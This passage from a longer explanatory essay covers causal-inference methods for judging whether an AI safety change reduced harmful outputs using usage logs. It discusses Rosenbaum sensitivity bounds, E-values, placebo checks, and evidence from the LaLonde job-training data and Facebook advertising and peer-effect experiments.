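The most obvious gap in a usage log is the user's intent. A nursing student and someone in despair can ask about an overdose in the same words. Bans can also distort a before-and-after comparison. If the developer bans a batch of abusive accounts in the week of the release, later conversations come from milder users, and the fall in harm looks like an effect of the safety change. Dropping the banned accounts from both periods doesn't solve this, because the developer picked them for the harm they caused in the first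 period, so removing them makes that period look too safe. News events can change what people ask about within a day. Developers also release several product changes at once, as OpenAI did in October 2025.

Bans, news and other releases mainly threaten comparisons across time, while intent can bias any comparison without random assignment.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

The analyst can't adjust for an unrecorded factor, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the result by itself. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced the usual method for matched pairs in 1987. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) still treats it as the classic framework.

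Take two conversations with the same recorded covariates. Rosenbaum's method supposes that a hidden factor could make the odds of treatment for one of them up to Γ (gamma) times the odds for the other:

1/Γ ≤ (odds for one conversation) / (odds for the other) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, both units in a matched pair had the same odds of getting the safety change. If Γ is 2, one could have had up to twice the other's odds.

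Now suppose the safety change had no effect on any conversation. In a pair with one harmful output, that output would have been harmful with or without the change. The only uncertainty is whether it belongs to the treated conversation or the control. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the limits on the probability that it belongs to the control:

1/(1 + Γ) ≤ probability ≤ Γ/(1 + Γ)

In an earlier example with 100,000 matched pairs, a safety change halved harm from 0.10% to 0.05%. About 150 of those pairs would differ in outcome, 100 with harm only in the control conversation and 50 with harm only in the treated one. The test is McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, which uses only these 150 pairs, as *Extended Sensitivity Analysis for Heterogeneous Unmeasured Confounding* (2017) notes.

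At Γ = 1.5, the worst-case probability is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Chance and the hidden factor together would then put the harm in the control in 90 of the 150 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 6. The actual count is 100, so

z = (100 − 90) / 6 ≈ 1.67

Analysts raise Γ in steps and report the worst-case p-value at each step, as *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) describes.

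| Γ | Worst-case probability | Expected pairs with harm only in the control | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75 | 4.08 | 0.00002 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 83 | 2.74 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 90 | 1.67 | 0.048 |
| 1.75 | 0.64 | 95 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a z above 1.645, so the finding stops being significant just above Γ = 1.5. (An exact binomial calculation puts the limit just below 1.5.) A hidden factor of this strength could have produced the result even if the safety change had no effect, though the change may still have had one.

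To see how strong that is, suppose the hidden factor is whether the user is cautious or careless, and take a pair with one user of each kind and one harmful output. If caution doubles the odds of having the safety change, the cautious user is the treated one with probability 2/3. If carelessness makes harm four times as likely, the harmful output belongs to the careless user with probability 4/5. The probability that the harm is in the control is then

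(2/3 × 4/5) + (1/3 × 1/5) = 0.6

which is the worst case for Γ = 1.5. A trait like this could explain the whole finding, but only if the two users differed on it in every one of the 150 pairs.

More data raises the limit, but never above 2, because at Γ = 2 the hidden factor alone would produce a two-to-one split. With the same split, ten times as many pairs raise the limit from 1.5 to about 1.8, and a hundred times as many raise it to about 1.9. In the refusal study, Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 main cases exceed 3, but a safety change that halves a rare harm cannot reach 3, however large the log.

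The worst case can also be too pessimistic. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) objects that Γ describes the most biased pair, although the average bias may be much smaller. Suppose a hidden factor completely determined who got the change in 15 of the 150 pairs and had no influence in the other 135. The true Γ would be infinite, but the expected count would be only 15 + 67.5 = 82.5, three standard deviations below the observed 100.

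A hidden factor can undermine a finding that harm fell only if conversations that were already safer were more likely to get the change, as when cautious users opt in.

### The E-value and its critics

The E-value is a similar measure based on the risk ratio, so it doesn't require pairs. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it as the minimum strength of association that hidden confounders would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. The formula is

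E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio after matching. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. Halving harm gives a ratio of 0.5, which becomes 2, so the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To explain the fall, a dangerous trait would have to be 3.4 times as common among the controls as among the treated conversations, and it would also have to make harm 3.4 times as likely.

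A stronger association on one side can make up for a weaker one on the other. If a hidden trait is a times as common in one group and makes harm b times as likely, the largest risk ratio it can create is

(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

In the constructed example from the start, high-risk prompts were four times as common in the treated group as in the untreated group, and they produced harm eight times as often as low-risk prompts. The formula limits the bias from such a confounder to a factor of 32/11, or about 2.9. The actual confounding multiplied the expected harm rate by 2.75 (6.6% against 2.4%). A hidden confounder as strong as prompt risk could therefore account for an observed drop in harm of more than half.

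In a before-and-after comparison, the E-value can be badly misleading. If a news event coincides with the release, every treated conversation comes after it and every control comes before it. The ratio a is then infinite, and the limit is b. An event that halved the risk of harm would explain the entire result, even though a reader would infer from the E-value of 3.4 that only something much stronger could. Γ has the same weakness, since no finite value covers a factor that separates the groups completely.

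Blum, Tan and Ioannidis surveyed 87 articles and found that researchers often use E-values carelessly. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) responds to their survey. Only 39% of the articles named a specific unadjusted confounder, and 38% reported an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. Omitting the interval's E-value can hide the fact that the interval already includes no effect, in which case its E-value is 1. The interval's E-value was 1 in at least a quarter of the studies that judged confounding unlikely to affect their results.

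VanderWeele and Mathur, who helped develop the E-value and defend it, accept much of this. They reject any universal cutoff for a large E-value and concede that even a large one is weak evidence when several important confounders are missing. They also think authors may report E-values mainly when the values are favorable. But papers without E-values were hardly better. In the same survey, 52 of the 69 comparison papers without them didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

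They recommend reporting the E-value for the confidence limit nearer to no effect. In the example, the confidence interval for the risk ratio is about 0.36 to 0.70, and the E-value for 0.70 is 2.2. They also recommend naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with the associations of covariates the study did measure. If past flags make harm five times as likely in the log, a developer can't dismiss a hidden trait that makes harm 2.2 times as likely.

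### Placebo checks

Γ and the E-value measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the estimate, not whether one exists. A placebo check tests for one by repeating the analysis where the true effect should be zero. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes such checks as essential for judging whether an estimate is credible.

One test replaces the outcome with something the safety change could not have affected. The best choice is usually harm in the same users' conversations before the release. The analyst leaves this earlier harm out of the matching covariates, matches again, and compares it between the groups. If the treated users had less earlier harm than the matched comparison users, the groups differ in some way that the remaining covariates don't capture.

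Another possible placebo outcome is a kind of harm that the change doesn't target. If a new filter covers only weapons, the rate of hateful outputs should stay the same. If it also falls, a wave of bans or a change in the judge may be responsible. The placebo outcome must depend on the suspected confounder, or the check will pass even when that confounder biases the estimate. The filter could also affect hateful outputs indirectly, for example by driving some users away.

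A second version repeats the whole analysis, including the matching, for fake release dates, using only data from before the real release. With 19 fake dates, the fall at the real date should be larger than the fall at any of them. If nothing had happened on the real date and the dates were otherwise alike, the real date would have a one in 20 chance of showing the largest fall. This test detects ordinary drift, but not a ban or a product update on the real date.

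The analyst can also use two control groups that should produce the same estimate. For a parental-control setting, one group could be families that adopted it a few months later, and the other could be families that never did. If harm appears to fall by 0.05 percentage points against the first group and 0.01 against the second, at least one comparison is confounded, unless the two comparisons cover different kinds of treated families. If the two estimates agree, both may still have the same bias.

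A failed check is a warning, but its meaning depends on what the analyst left out of it. When earlier harm serves as the placebo outcome, it can't also be a covariate. The check therefore can't show whether it failed only because earlier harm is an important confounder, which the main analysis does adjust for, or because some unrecorded trait drives both earlier and later harm.

Passing the placebo check is weak evidence against unmeasured confounding when harm is rare. Suppose that before the release, 100,000 matched pairs produced 80 harmful outputs among the future treated users and 100 among the controls. The difference of 20 isn't significant (z is about 1.5), so the check passes. But if the same gap continued after the release, it would account for 20 of the 50 harmful outputs that the safety change seemed to prevent. The analyst should therefore report the interval for the placebo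 estimate, not just that the check passed. Here it runs from 46 fewer harmful outputs among the future treated users to 6 more. A more common outcome, such as a high moderation score, gives a more precise check if it depends on the same hidden traits. Replaying prompts or running a small randomised holdout is a stronger check than a placebo, if the developer can do either.

### The job-training dispute

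The most direct test of these methods is to hide the control group of a randomised experiment, estimate the effect without it, and compare the result with the experiment's. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the US job-training program whose data Iacus and colleagues later used. The program served people with very poor job prospects, and its evaluation randomly assigned about half the participants to a control group. The experiment showed that training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

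LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the randomised controls with people from two national surveys. The trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 in one and $19,000 in the other. LaLonde tried several regression models, and the estimates varied widely and often showed large losses. Iacus and colleagues also estimated a loss for the matched trainees, using one of the same surveys.

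In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 of the original 297 trainees, and used propensity score matching and stratification. The experimental effect in this group was $1,794, and their estimates came close to it. They credited this to comparing the trainees only with survey members who resembled them.

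Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd disputed Dehejia and Wahba's result in papers from 2001 and 2005. On LaLonde's original male sample, propensity score matching estimates did not match the experimental result. Dehejia and Wahba's success seemed to depend on which trainees they had kept in their sample, and on having two years of earlier earnings instead of one.

After trimming the samples to improve overlap, Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with ten methods, including matching, entropy balancing and doubly robust estimation. With the larger survey as the control group, the estimates clustered around the experimental result of $1,911 for the trimmed sample. With the smaller survey, the estimates were all negative, while the experiment showed a gain of $306, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance.

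They then ran a placebo check, using 1975 earnings as the outcome. Training began after 1975, so the true effect was zero. With the randomised controls, the estimates were close to zero. With controls from either survey, all of the methods estimated large, statistically significant losses, even after trimming. In the main analysis, the estimates from the larger survey had been close to the experimental result. Imbens and Xu conclude that this agreement may have given researchers false confidence.

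As with the judges data, agreement between methods is poor evidence that the answer is correct, because any unmeasured confounding biases them all. Effects for particular kinds of people were even harder to recover. In the untrimmed sample with the larger survey, the estimated effects for individual trainees ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102. With the randomised controls, they ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. Even if a developer gets a plausible overall effect, the estimates for each topic or risk level may be less accurate.

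Imbens and Xu also give a more encouraging example, a study of how lottery prizes affected winners' later earnings. The study had six years of pre-lottery earnings data for each person, and it passed the placebo checks.

### Facebook's advertising experiments

Usage logs are more like online platform records than earnings surveys. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) examined 15 Facebook advertising experiments with 500 million observations. Each experiment had a randomised control group that never saw the ad. The team set that group aside and compared people who saw the ad with eligible people who didn't.

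The covariates included age, location, recent activity and a score that summarized thousands of behavioral variables. In half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was still wrong by a factor of three, whichever method the team used. The team also simulated a hidden covariate strong enough to remove the error. In some experiments, this covariate had to explain more than all the recorded covariates together. Judging hidden confounders by the strength of the recorded ones, as the guidance on E-values recommends, may therefore underestimate them.

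In a later, larger study, *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 experiments, which measured 1,673 outcomes, and more than 5,000 features of each user. They compared stratification on the propensity score, with 100 strata, and double machine learning, using deep learning models for both. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which seeing the ad raised the outcome.

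| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjusting by stratification gave a more accurate estimate than the raw comparison for 81% to 87% of outcomes, depending on the step. But it removed at least half of the error for only about 40% of outcomes, and at least four fifths for 8% to 15%. Double machine learning removed at least four fifths of the error for 20% to 42% of outcomes. The version that Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer published in 2023 has slightly different figures but the same conclusion.

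### Peer effects with thousands of covariates

In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) had much better results on the same platform. They studied whether people share a web link because a friend has shared it. In the experiment, Facebook randomly withheld some friends' posts from users' feeds. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw a friend's post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook withheld it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

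Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the 0.019% with an estimate from 677 million observations outside the experiment, again using propensity score strata.

| Adjustment | Times as likely to share | Error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22 | 231% |
| All basic traits and activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| Basic traits, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
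| Basic traits, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| All 3,719 covariates | 7.4 | just under 10% |

One covariate, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, removed about 90% of the bias. Thousands of less specific covariates removed less without it, but they helped when added to it. The full set removed 97% of the bias, and the remaining error was small enough to be due to chance.

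This adjustment worked mainly for popular websites. For the least popular fifth of sites, hardly anyone had shared a link from the site before, and the adjusted estimates were about as biased as the raw ones. Eckles and Bakshy warn against relying on such adjustments for rare or new behavior.

### Why rich records worked in one setting and not the other

Part of the contrast comes from the size of the effects. A friend's post made sharing almost seven times as likely, while a typical ad raised purchases by 5%. The same error in the estimated baseline, the rate without the treatment, distorts the estimate of a small effect much more than that of a large one. Measured as a difference in sharing rates, even the raw estimate of the peer effect was only 13% too high.

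Comparing the baselines is therefore fairer. With all 3,719 covariates, Eckles and Bakshy's baseline was about 9% too low. Judging from the median lifts, the advertising study's baselines were roughly 15% to 30% too low with double machine learning and 36% to 57% too low with stratification, though the medians may come from different campaigns. The peer-effects study still did much better with the same general method, but the gap is smaller than in the headline errors.

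If a safety change halves harm from 0.10% to 0.05%, the true fall is 0.050 percentage points. A baseline estimate that is 9% too low would reduce the estimated fall to 0.041 points. One that is 30% too low would reduce it to 0.020, and one that is 50% too low would reduce it to zero. If the change cut harm by only 20%, a baseline 20% too low would be enough to reduce the estimated fall to zero.

The rest of the contrast probably comes from how people got the treatment. Whether someone sees a friend's link depends largely on stable interests they share with their friends, and six months of past sharing measures those interests well. An auction decides who sees an ad. It runs while the person is using the platform, and its result depends on current predictions of how likely they are to buy and on competing advertisers. The advertising study had some records of past purchases and similar actions,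 so missing history can't be the whole explanation. But it recorded most user features only once, on the Sunday before the campaign, and Facebook's prediction only when the auction first considered the user. Later changes in either could still affect who saw the ad.

Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the models. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that recorded the details of each bid and agreed with an experimental result. That supports their view, though neither they nor Eckles and Bakshy tested the competing explanations directly. The two studies also had different control groups. In the median ad experiment, 77% of eligible people saw the ad, so the other 23% had to serve as controls, and many of them may have been less active online.

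A safety router resembles the ad auction because it uses a fresh prediction of the outcome to decide who gets the treatment. Matching only on account age, topic and last month's flags could leave as much bias as there was in the advertising data. But a developer can log what the router used for each message and match on it, provided the routing includes some randomness. Logging this is far easier than storing the details of billions of auctions.

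An opt-in setting is closer to the peer-effects study, since users choose it partly because of lasting habits and concerns. The most valuable covariate is then probably the user's own history of the same harm, measured before the release. This history will help little with new accounts or new kinds of misuse. Most established users will also have no recorded harm, so an analyst can't use it to tell which of them are dangerous.
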